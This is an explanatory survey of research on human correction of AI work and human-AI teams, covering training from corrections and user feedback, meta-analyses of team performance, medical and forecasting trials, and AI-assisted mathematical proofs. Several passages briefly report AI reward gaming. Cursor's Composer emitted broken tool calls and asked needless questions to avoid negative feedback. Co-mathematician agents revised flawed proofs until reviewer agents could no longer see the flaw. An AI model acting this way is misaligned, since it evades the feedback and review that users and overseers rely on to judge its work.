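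In *InT* (short for Intervention Training), Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a less resource-intensive method in which a model corrects its own first mistake. The method addresses a weakness of rewarding only final answers, which treats every step in a failed solution as equally bad, even if the first 50 were right. If every attempt at a problem fails, the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. At the start of training, this happened with more than 80% of the problems in the researchers' olympiad-level training set.

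InT works like this:

1. The model attempts a problem and gets it wrong.
2. The same model receives its failed solution and a correct reference solution, compares them and identifies its first wrong step.
3. It writes one replacement for that step, typically well under a page long. The researchers discard replacements that give away the final answer.
4. The model continues from the replacement 32 times. The researchers keep the correction only if at least one attempt succeeds.
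5. The model trains on its original solution up to the error, followed by the replacement step. It then goes through ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the pencil problem, the training text would end with 14 × 12 = 168 and leave out the lines after it. In a test, the trained model solved 111 of 235 problems when the training text included a full successful ending, compared with 202 when it did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying whole endings leaves the model less room to explore other solutions during reinforcement learning.

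The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in several ways and tested it on four sets of difficult mathematics problems, including IMO-AnswerBench, which contains olympiad-level problems.

| Training | Average on four tests | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.1% | 11.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.0% | 23.5% |
| Reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 11.6% |
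| Fully rewritten solutions, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| InT, then reinforcement learning | 34.9% | 25.6% |

The paper highlights a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but reinforcement learning alone produced almost 12 of them. The remaining difference of about two points amounts to less than one problem, because the researchers used only 40 of the test's problems. The paper's averages, 28.3% for reinforcement learning alone and 33.7% with InT, include results on the training problems. Without those results, as in the table, InT's advantage falls from over five points to three.

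Training on complete, correct reference solutions made the model worse, while training on small repairs to its own work helped. This fits the lesson from imitation learning. The reference solutions, written by people or by Google's Gemini, used steps that the small model would rarely have written, while InT changed one step in the model's own text. Human experts may therefore help more by correcting a model's attempts than by writing complete solutions for it to learn from.

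Yang and colleagues' results show how much the reference solution contributed. On 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each, its success rate was 0.07% when it continued from its own error, 0.17% when it continued from a repair it wrote without the reference, and 1.56% when it continued from a repair it wrote with the reference. The model could compare two solutions much better than it could find and fix a mistake unaided. The researchers didn't test human-written repairs, so their results can't show whether a mathematician would have done better than the model.

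InT therefore still relies on human knowledge, since people had already written solutions to many of its problems. But one solution can support corrections to any number of failed attempts, whereas a human reviewer would have to read each attempt.

### When there is no reference solution

Much of the work people give agents has no reference solution. An unfinished research paper has no correct version to compare a draft with, and two users may want different things from the same request. Single steps are also harder to judge, because whether a step was good may depend on how the whole task turns out. A person can then take the role the reference solution had in InT, for example by supplying a fact the agent didn't have, a requirement nobody had written down, or the judgment that one objection matters more than the others.

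Users already provide such information when they reply to an agent. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns those replies into training data in two ways. First, a judge model scores each of the agent's actions as good, bad or neutral based on the user's reply. "Thanks, looks good" counts in the agent's favour, while asking the same question again counts against it. Second, if the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short hint.

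To learn from the hint, the system adds it to the original request and calculates how likely the model would be to write each piece of its earlier response. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities when it sees the request without the hint. Nearly every turn has a score, and fewer have a hint, but the hint can show which parts of the response were wrong, while the score gives little information about what to change.

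In tests with simulated users from different professions, the model adapted to a user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions. Real users may be less consistent and may not explain why they are unhappy. To make simulations more useful, *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user whose thoughts and reactions become coaching notes on the agent's individual responses. This can produce far more feedback than real users would give, but developers can't use it to discover needs that the simulation doesn't represent.

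In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor said it trains its agent, Composer, on billions of small pieces of text from real interactions and can produce a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, the agent's edits survived more often (up 2.28%) and dissatisfied follow-up messages became less common (down 3.13%). The gains are modest and Cursor measured them itself, but they come from people doing their own work. In May, Cursor described a more targeted method for Composer 2.5 that uses written feedback to change the model's behaviour on a particular turn.

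Composer also learned to avoid criticism without doing better work. It sometimes produced broken tool calls, which avoided a negative reward, and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since users can't reject an edit that hasn't been made. Training agents to ask questions can have a similar side effect even without user feedback. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began asking needless questions in other conversations until its developers penalised such questions.

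*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a user's next message may add information, approve an action, reject a proposal or clear up a misunderstanding, and that such reactions "are not correctness labels". Its method therefore combines them with a check of whether the whole task succeeded. That check is easy for a task like changing a flight booking in a database, but much harder for one like writing a good report.

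User corrections may also become less reliable as the agent improves, because false alarms make up a larger share of the objections. A developer who trained on users' objections to a very good agent could teach it to undo good work.

Accepted edits have the opposite problem, because training that treats them as successes also rewards the mistakes that users miss. The agent could then become more convincing without becoming more accurate, as the question-answering model did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. CARE, the review system that learns from its reviewers' decisions, avoids this problem only by assuming that the reviewers are always right. A developer who relies on ordinary users could instead pay experts to check a random sample of edits, including accepted ones, and use their findings to correct the training data.

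## Human-AI teams compared with AI alone

Researchers have to score the person, the AI and the human-AI team on the same task to find out whether the team does better than the AI alone. Experiments on single steps, such as noticing an error or acting on a correction, can't show this.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered experiments of this kind published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria, which included reporting all three scores. Those papers contained 106 experiments and 370 results, called effect sizes. Their meta-analysis averaged these results across studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

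The studies measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g to make them comparable. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. A correction then removes the slight exaggeration that small samples produce. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. Hedges' g doesn't measure practical importance, because the same 2-point gain produces a large g if everyone scores about the same and a small g if scores vary widely.

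| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

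On average, the teams scored higher than the person alone (augmentation) but not higher than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (synergy). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a typical team would have scored 6.4 points above the first benchmark and 2.3 points below the second.

Augmentation by itself is weak evidence that the person contributed anything, because a person who copied a more accurate AI would also produce it. Augmentation was especially large (0.74) where the AI alone outperformed the person alone, even though those teams did worse than their AI.

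Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments on two tasks in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

The people classifying birds were better at choosing between their own answers and the AI's than the people judging hotel reviews, according to a rough calculation. It assumes that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's and that people kept any answer on which both agreed. When only one party was right, the people judging hotel reviews would have chosen the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 69% if they had always followed the AI. The people classifying birds would have chosen it about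 86% of the time.

Results varied widely between studies, and sampling error accounted for only about 2% of that variation, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular workplace.

### Newer models, similar results

Most of the AI systems in those studies were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI, and used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.53.

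Only 171 of those effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these experiments, teams did worse on average than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding 8 unusual experiments of the 54 changed the average g to −0.20. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments because they tested many factors.

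The automation could have introduced errors. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, although an auditing agent from a different developer found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now old. Newer models will more often outperform the humans they are teamed with, and the 2024 analysis found that teams did worst in such cases.

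### Whether people found out if they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies from the 2024 analysis. Only 10 of them provided outcome feedback, which means showing people the right answer after they have made a decision. Without it, people have little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. In the typical study, people came for a single session and answered about 30 questions without practice or feedback.

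| Studies | Effect sizes | Average synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

These are Bayesian intervals, so under the assumptions of the analysis, each has a 95% chance of containing the true average. With feedback, the average could be anything from a small loss to a small gain. Only the interval for teams given explanations without feedback clearly excludes zero, so the evidence that these teams lose accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that feedback turns the loss into a gain.

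Feedback could plausibly help, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to distrust. In three studies with data on individual decisions, people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

However, no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The table compares studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and any of these differences could have caused the gap. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from at most four studies. If the people in those studies were unusually good at the tasks, their teams would have done better even without feedback. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the factors in the 2024 analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same, but this can't rule out factors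 that nobody recorded.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* suggests that the earlier assessment of teams was too pessimistic. That may be true, but showing it would take an experiment that assigns feedback at random.

Feedback is also hard to provide at work, because a team is needed only when the right answer isn't already known. A company could still have its reviewers practise on old cases with known answers.

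### Advising a person and correcting an AI

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Few of the studies had a person correct an AI's reasoning and then let the AI continue. Berger and colleagues counted only 2 of the 370 effect sizes in which the AI's answer took effect unless the person vetoed it. All the experiments took place in laboratories or online.

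A person advised by an AI decides every case, so s and r in the bookkeeping formula are both 1. The person also writes the final answer, so u is also 1. With the invented values used earlier, f = 0.6 and h = 0.05, the person would make the results worse whenever the AI alone was right more than about 92% of the time. If the person saw only 70% of the AI's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, that threshold would rise to about 98%.

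Some of the losses in these studies therefore probably come from having a person decide every case. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, people decided only the doubtful cases, and the combination did better than the AI alone.

Pointing to a wrong step can also take less knowledge than answering the question. The meta-analyses measure how well people use an AI's advice, which is only indirect evidence of how well they would correct its work. Tests of edited reasoning provide more direct evidence.

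### Doctors with a model and the model alone

Several medical trials have compared physicians using a model with the model alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians who could use a language model alongside their usual resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone, OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, about eight times the difference between the two groups of physicians.

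*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on decisions about patients' care. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, notes that physicians with GPT-4 in that trial scored higher but took longer than those without it, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Only 25 of the 400 scored cases came from the model alone, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

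Whatever makes good advice convincing can also make bad advice convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that a model's help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. At those rates, a citation does more good than harm only if the model gives correct advice to wrong physicians at least 1.3 times as often as it gives wrong advice to right ones.

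### Combining diagnoses with a formula

A formula can combine the judgments of doctors and models without showing either party the other's answer. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, tested this on 2,133 written cases. They used 40,762 diagnoses from physicians, most of them ranked lists, and lists from five models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Their method works like this:

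1. A program converts each diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that different names for the same disease count as one answer.
2. A diagnosis earns one point for first place on a list, half a point for second place, a third of a point for third place, and so on.
3. The program multiplies these points by a weight based on how accurate the physicians or that model had been on other cases.
4. It adds up the points and ranks the diagnoses.

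Suppose a doctor ranks a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second, while a model ranks heart failure first and the blood clot second. If the doctor's weight is 1 and the model's is 1.2, heart failure gets 1.2 points, pneumonia gets 0.5, and the blood clot gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The blood clot comes first in the combined ranking, although the model, the more accurate of the two, ranked it second.

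Four of the five models did better than the average physician, but adding a single physician's diagnoses improved the results of all five. The best model improved the least. This is clear evidence of synergy, which the randomised trials did not provide. It suggests that physicians often know something useful but have trouble recognising when to overrule a model. The comparison with the trials is indirect, because they used different cases and scoring.

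Physicians could help because they and the models often failed on different cases. The model that missed the fewest diagnoses still left the right one off its list in 34% of cases, and individual physicians named it in about 30% of those. Both therefore missed it in about 24% of all cases. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases overall, so both would have missed it in only about 17% if their errors had been unrelated. The difference suggests that some cases were hard for everyone. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were also less likely to choose the same wrong diagnosis than two models were, so wrong answers received fewer points.

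All five models date from 2023 or 2024. If a current model missed only 5% of the diagnoses, physicians could add much less, and only by being right on those difficult cases.

### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose 100 people will attend a meeting. A person predicts 90 and a model predicts 110, so their average is exactly right. If both had predicted 110, the average would also be 110, which is no better than the model's prediction alone.

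Over many forecasts, suppose that the person and the model have the same typical error, σ, and that neither tends to be too high or too low overall. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if the errors always match, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one party tends to be too high when the other is too low. The average of the two forecasts has a typical error of

σ√((1 + ρ)/2)

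If σ is 10, averaging reduces the typical error to 7.1 when the errors are unrelated, but only to 9.5 when ρ is 0.8.

The more accurate the model is than the person, the less correlated their errors must be for the person's estimate to help. Suppose the model's typical error is 10 and the person's is 20. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average has a typical error of 11.2, which is worse than the model alone. Giving the person only a fifth of the weight reduces it to 8.9. But if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5 or more, the best weighted average gives the person no weight. This limit is the model's typical error divided by the person's, so it falls as the model improves.

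Shared errors are a different problem from the double-counting in the MIT study of shared evidence. Even someone who weighs all the evidence correctly gains nothing from a forecast that duplicates their own.

### People and bots as forecasters

AI has recently caught up with some of the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus by an average of 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large by chance about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

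Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test for superforecasters, people who have excellent forecasting records.

The Metaculus result shows how good AI alone has become, but not how well a mixed team would do. In 2025, people were clearly better than AI at forecasting, the kind of task on which the 2024 meta-analysis found gains from human-AI teams. A year later, neither side had a clear lead. Adding forecasters doesn't necessarily help, either. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

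When two parties are about equally accurate, the value of combining them depends on how much their errors overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of people and GPT-5 on two sets of predictions. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

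On ForecastBench, combining the human and model forecasts produced no visible improvement over the best use of the human forecasts alone. On the survey experiments, combining them reduced the average squared error by about 3%. People were much more accurate than the model there, so this counts as a small synergy.

Byun and Wilder also worked out when a person can safely use an AI whose accuracy they don't know. In their main mathematical model, a combination that never does worse than the person alone, and sometimes does better, is possible only if

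γ < δN

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. Covariance is correlation multiplied by the spread of both quantities. N is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that comes from error. If δ is 0.4 and N is 0.25, γ must be below 0.1. For a more accurate person with an N of 0.1, γ must be below 0.04. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth could benefit from almost any new information in them.

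The researchers also tried instructing the model to reason differently from people. Asking it to take a contrarian view of the survey experiments lowered the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's own squared error rose by 23%, but the combined forecast improved to about 6% better than the human one. None of the other instructions produced a negative correlation on either set.

The very high correlation on ForecastBench may be misleading, because its questions have yes-or-no outcomes. If one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 70%, both forecasts will be too low if it happens and too high if it doesn't, so their errors will be correlated even if they reasoned in completely different ways. The reported squared errors, 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model, are also strangely high, since anyone could score 0.25 by answering 50% every time. The survey experiments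 are better evidence that people and models make different mistakes.

### Working together over several rounds

A formula that combines finished answers can't use what a person and an AI might learn from each other in conversation. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, propose two requirements for an AI that works with a person over several rounds:

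- **Avoiding counterfactual harm:** if the person is already considering the right answer, the AI should rarely leave it out of its own suggestions.
- **Complementarity:** if the person has missed the right answer, the AI should suggest it reasonably often.

In each round, the person lists some possible answers and the AI responds with its own list. Both can also send messages. The AI has one threshold for including answers from the person's list and another for adding new ones. The right answer becomes known after the conversation, and the system then updates both thresholds. For the first requirement, the update is

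new τ = max(0, τ + η(E − ε))

Here τ is the threshold, and a higher value lets the AI include less likely answers. E is 1 if the AI fails by leaving out a right answer that the person had listed, and 0 otherwise. The user chooses ε, the acceptable failure rate, and η controls how quickly the threshold changes. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each failure raises the threshold by 0.095 and each problem without a failure lowers it by 0.005. One failure therefore offsets 19 problems without one, which keeps the failure rate near 5%.

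Noorani and colleagues prove that the average failure rate over T problems is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT), no matter how the person behaves. With these values, the average failure rate after 1,000 problems is at most 6.1%. But an AI could meet both requirements by listing every possible answer, so a low failure rate is useful only if the lists are short.

The researchers tested the method with 50 people, who each did 20 rounds of counting shapes in a cluttered image. People saw the image for one second and guessed a range of three numbers. An AI with a noisy copy of the image then suggested a list of numbers, and people saw the image again for half a second before revising their guess. In one version, people abandoned a right answer 35.3% of the time when the AI had left it out, compared with 5.1% when the AI had included it. In another, people who had missed the right answer found it 35.8%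 of the time when the AI suggested it, compared with 6.4% when it didn't.

The AI may have left out right answers mainly on difficult images, where people were also less certain. However, the researchers also randomly assigned people to versions with different acceptable rates of leaving out the right answer. People abandoned right answers more often when that rate was 30% than when it was 5%. This is better evidence that the AI's lists influenced their decisions, although it doesn't show that the pairs did better than the AI alone.

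In this experiment, the AI responded to a person's answers, whereas in human correction a person responds to the AI's. The same two requirements would still be useful. A company could set a limit on the share of right answers that correction makes wrong and a target for the share of wrong answers that it fixes, and check both on cases where the right answer later becomes known.

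## Human correction in mathematical research

In mathematics, the right answer often becomes known later because people or programs can check a finished proof step by step. Mathematicians who use AI also tend to publish accounts of who did what. These accounts show that the human role changed considerably between the spring and autumn of 2026.

### A rejected proof and its repair

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is a group of agents that run on ordinary Gemini models. They work on a problem for hours while a mathematician reads their reports and sends instructions. Some agents search the literature, run code or write proofs, and reviewer agents must approve each report before it counts as finished. If they don't, the system warns the user that the report may contain unresolved problems. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Oxford mathematician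 Marc Lackenby used the system to settle a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory.

A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the eight ways of turning or flipping a square so that it fits its own outline. A presentation describes a group by naming a few basic operations and listing rules that they obey. For the square, these can be a quarter turn σ and a flip τ, with three rules:

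σ⁴ = 1, τ² = 1, τ⁻¹στ = σ³

Here 1 means doing nothing. A presentation is "just finite" if it describes a finite group but dropping any one of its rules makes the group infinite. This one isn't, because dropping the first rule leaves a finite group with 16 elements. Changing σ³ to σ⁻¹ in the third rule gives a just finite presentation of the same eight operations. Problem 21.10 in the notebook was to determine whether every finite group has a just finite presentation.

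The exchange went as follows:

1. Lackenby typed in the problem. The system confirmed what it meant and started two lines of work, one to prove the statement and one to disprove it.
2. An agent had a computer search for presentations that aren't just finite, found two and worked out how to make more. It recognised that this didn't answer the question, since the same group may have another presentation that is just finite, and submitted a report with a sharper conjecture.
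3. During the review, a reviewer agent saw a way to prove the original statement. The first agent switched to writing that up.
4. A reviewer found a gap in the new proof that the agents couldn't close, and the system marked the proof as incorrect.
5. Lackenby read it anyway. He found a "really, really clever proof strategy" in it, and the reviewer's criticism made him realise that he knew how to fill the gap.
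6. He explained the repair. The system confirmed it and wrote a complete proof.
7. He generalised the result, added examples and asked for a final review, which found two minor issues for him to fix.

Lackenby (2026), in *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation*, says exactly where the agents got stuck. Their strategy replaces each rule r = 1 with two rules that involve a new operation b:

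r⁻¹br = b² and b⁻¹rb = r²

Together these two rules force both r and b to equal 1, so the group doesn't change. The proof must then show that dropping either rule makes the group infinite. Dropping the second leaves two smaller groups joined along the powers of r. One of them, H, is the group that the original presentation would describe without the rule r = 1. The joined group is infinite as long as H contains something besides powers of r, but the agents didn't know how to handle the case where H contains only powers of r.

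The published proof deals separately with cyclic groups, in which every element is a power of a single element. If H contains only powers of r, then both H and the original group are cyclic, so the awkward case can arise only for cyclic groups. In fact, it arises only for the group with one element, because adding the rule r = 1 to such an H turns every power of r into 1. The agents had built nearly the whole proof before stalling on this case.

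Here an AI reviewer found the gap and Lackenby repaired it, whereas in the 2023 experiments by Tyen and colleagues, people located the mistake and the model repaired it. Lackenby still had to see that a proof marked as wrong was worth saving. He thinks "the system works best when the user is familiar with the area."

Zheng and colleagues report that agents occasionally revise a flawed argument until the reviewers can no longer detect the flaw, and people then find the argument hard to untangle too. At other times the agents and reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. A mathematician who received either kind of draft would have much less to work with than Lackenby did.

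The system also corrected a user. Gergely Bérczi, another early user, gave it several conjectures about a sequence of coefficients, along with notes on methods he had tried. An agent calculated some examples and found that one conjecture was false as stated for n = 1 and n = 2. It dropped its original plan and produced a proof of the amended version. Mathematicians were still reviewing the proof when the paper appeared.

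### Proofs divided into steps

Lackenby had to read a whole draft to find what was worth keeping. *MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system designed to make this easier by dividing a proof into parts from the start. The mathematician states a theorem, and the system suggests several strategies, which the mathematician can edit, combine or discard. The system then turns the chosen strategy into a "proof blueprint", a flowchart of smaller claims with arrows showing which depend on which. Labels show whether each claim is open, in progress or verified.

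The mathematician can click on a box to edit the claim, ask for an explanation or have an agent prove it. If a claim is too hard, the system can give it its own blueprint, and repeat this until the pieces are small enough. Another agent keeps a matching version in the proof checker Lean, with a placeholder for each unproved claim. The blueprint resembles the editable trees and graphs that other researchers have built for chains of thought, but Lean can verify the proof in a finished box, so the mathematician only has to check that the box makes the right claim.

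Zhang and colleagues tried MathCoPilot on 12 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to solve. MathCoPilot proved nine on the first pass and a tenth after dividing the unfinished parts further.

This doesn't show how much the human contributed. MathCoPilot could look up known results, respond to Lean's error messages, try different methods and keep subdividing a problem, while GPT-5.4 had none of this support in its original attempts. The comparison had no group with the same tools and computing but no mathematician. More attempts alone might have solved many of the problems GPT-5.4 had failed. If it had an independent 20% chance of solving each problem on each new attempt, five more attempts per problem, with Lean checking the results, would solve about eight of the 12. That rate may be optimistic for problems chosen because the model had failed them, but nothing in the paper rules it out.

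The tenth success also involved changing the question. The benchmark problem was to prove that an integral behaves like a formula containing e^(3.98x) as x grows, but 3.98 is rounded from about 3.9807, so the statement is false if taken literally. At x = 10,000, the rounded formula is too small by a factor of roughly 1,300. MathCoPilot proved the formula with the exact exponent and, separately, that the exponent is within 0.001 of 3.98. This is better mathematics than the original problem called for, but Lean can't check whether it answers that problem.

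On two harder theorems about numerical methods for differential equations, 12 of 20 attempts produced files that Lean accepted. The accepted files often assumed the deepest parts of the analysis, because Lean's library didn't contain them, and proved only that the conclusion follows from those assumptions. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a file could easily think it proved more than it did.

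A similar system, MechMath, keeps errors from spreading by giving each agent its own workspace. Cao, Qiu and colleagues describe three kinds of repair in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026). If one step fails, the system gives that step to a fresh copy of the agent. If the plan is at fault, the system returns to planning, and if the work is deadlocked, it opens a new branch with different constraints. People can step in at set points to refine a proof or break a deadlock, using written progress notes. The system also turns recurring mistakes into written warnings for later sessions.

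Over two months, the system's developers and their collaborators used it to solve 11 problems, including some longstanding open questions. This shows that people working with the system can produce new mathematics. But the count doesn't give a success rate or show how many of the 11 would have stayed unsolved without human involvement.

### Results that needed less repair

Some projects have tried to record how much people contributed to AI-assisted mathematics. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They report one paper, on certain constants in arithmetic geometry, that the AI generated without human intervention, and another, on bounds for independent sets, that people and the AI produced together. They also suggest separate standard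 labels for how autonomously the AI worked and how new the result is.

Even the autonomous results needed people to select them, though nobody had to correct a step in the successful proofs. Aletheia worked through 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures and solved four autonomously. Mathematicians graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found 137 of them fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but didn't answer the question Erdős intended, which left 13 that did.

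In August 2026, *On Some More Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* presented further solutions to open problems, most of them from the collection that Lackenby had used. AI systems running OpenAI's 5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 helped find every solution. They suggested strategies, identified relevant results, designed searches and tested candidate constructions. The human authors then independently checked every argument and computation. Some of the problems needed only a finite search, the right reference or a short argument, so they may have been easier than they looked.

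By October, experts were improving AI proofs that were already correct. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve two problems: deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. For the first problem, the exponent in the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, that saves only about 1% on a list of a million numbers, but many other results had assumed that the exponent could not be lowered at all.

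Alman and Vassilevska Williams made a correct result more general and easier to follow. The bookkeeping formula does not measure this improvement, because it counts only wrong answers corrected and right answers made wrong.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds the cheapest way to connect a network in time proportional to the network's size. They wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their account in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

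Aaronson also reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some minus signs, and the determinant is quick to compute. The proofs show that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Both came with Lean versions, so people could check them without following the argument.

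### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Before Claude helped to prove the hypothesis, it produced a lesser result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic announced a paper on this result in August 2026. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called it significant progress on a related problem, but no progress on the hypothesis itself.

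The paper lists Claude as its author and credits the model with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the result, put it in context and took responsibility for communicating it. According to Anthropic, the result was an unintended by-product of a request about the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings.

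On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes him as saying that he had secretly planned to work on the problem since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the timeline of advances in Alpöge's letter runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof of a more general hypothesis on 16 November.

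Alpöge writes that he set them to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, then guided them to the right comparable setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In his example, an older proof of a related theorem relies on counting some zeros several times, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Using the ideas from the simplified setting, they imitated this with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that, for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or 1,000 links when X is a million.

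In this account, Alpöge directed the work by choosing the problem, recognising which ideas might fit together and deciding where to try them. Lackenby, by contrast, repaired one case in a nearly finished proof. But the account comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. It also can't show whether Claude would have found the same route unaided, or whether a less prepared mathematician could have guided it there.

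Independent mathematicians checked the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis by running it through several proof checkers, and nobody checked it by reading. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. At one line a second, reading it would take a person about 590 eight-hour days. The day after the announcement, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

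Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that experts still had to confirm that the theorem in Lean was the intended one. Lean does not check this, but people can, even when the proof is enormous, because the theorem's statement is fairly short.

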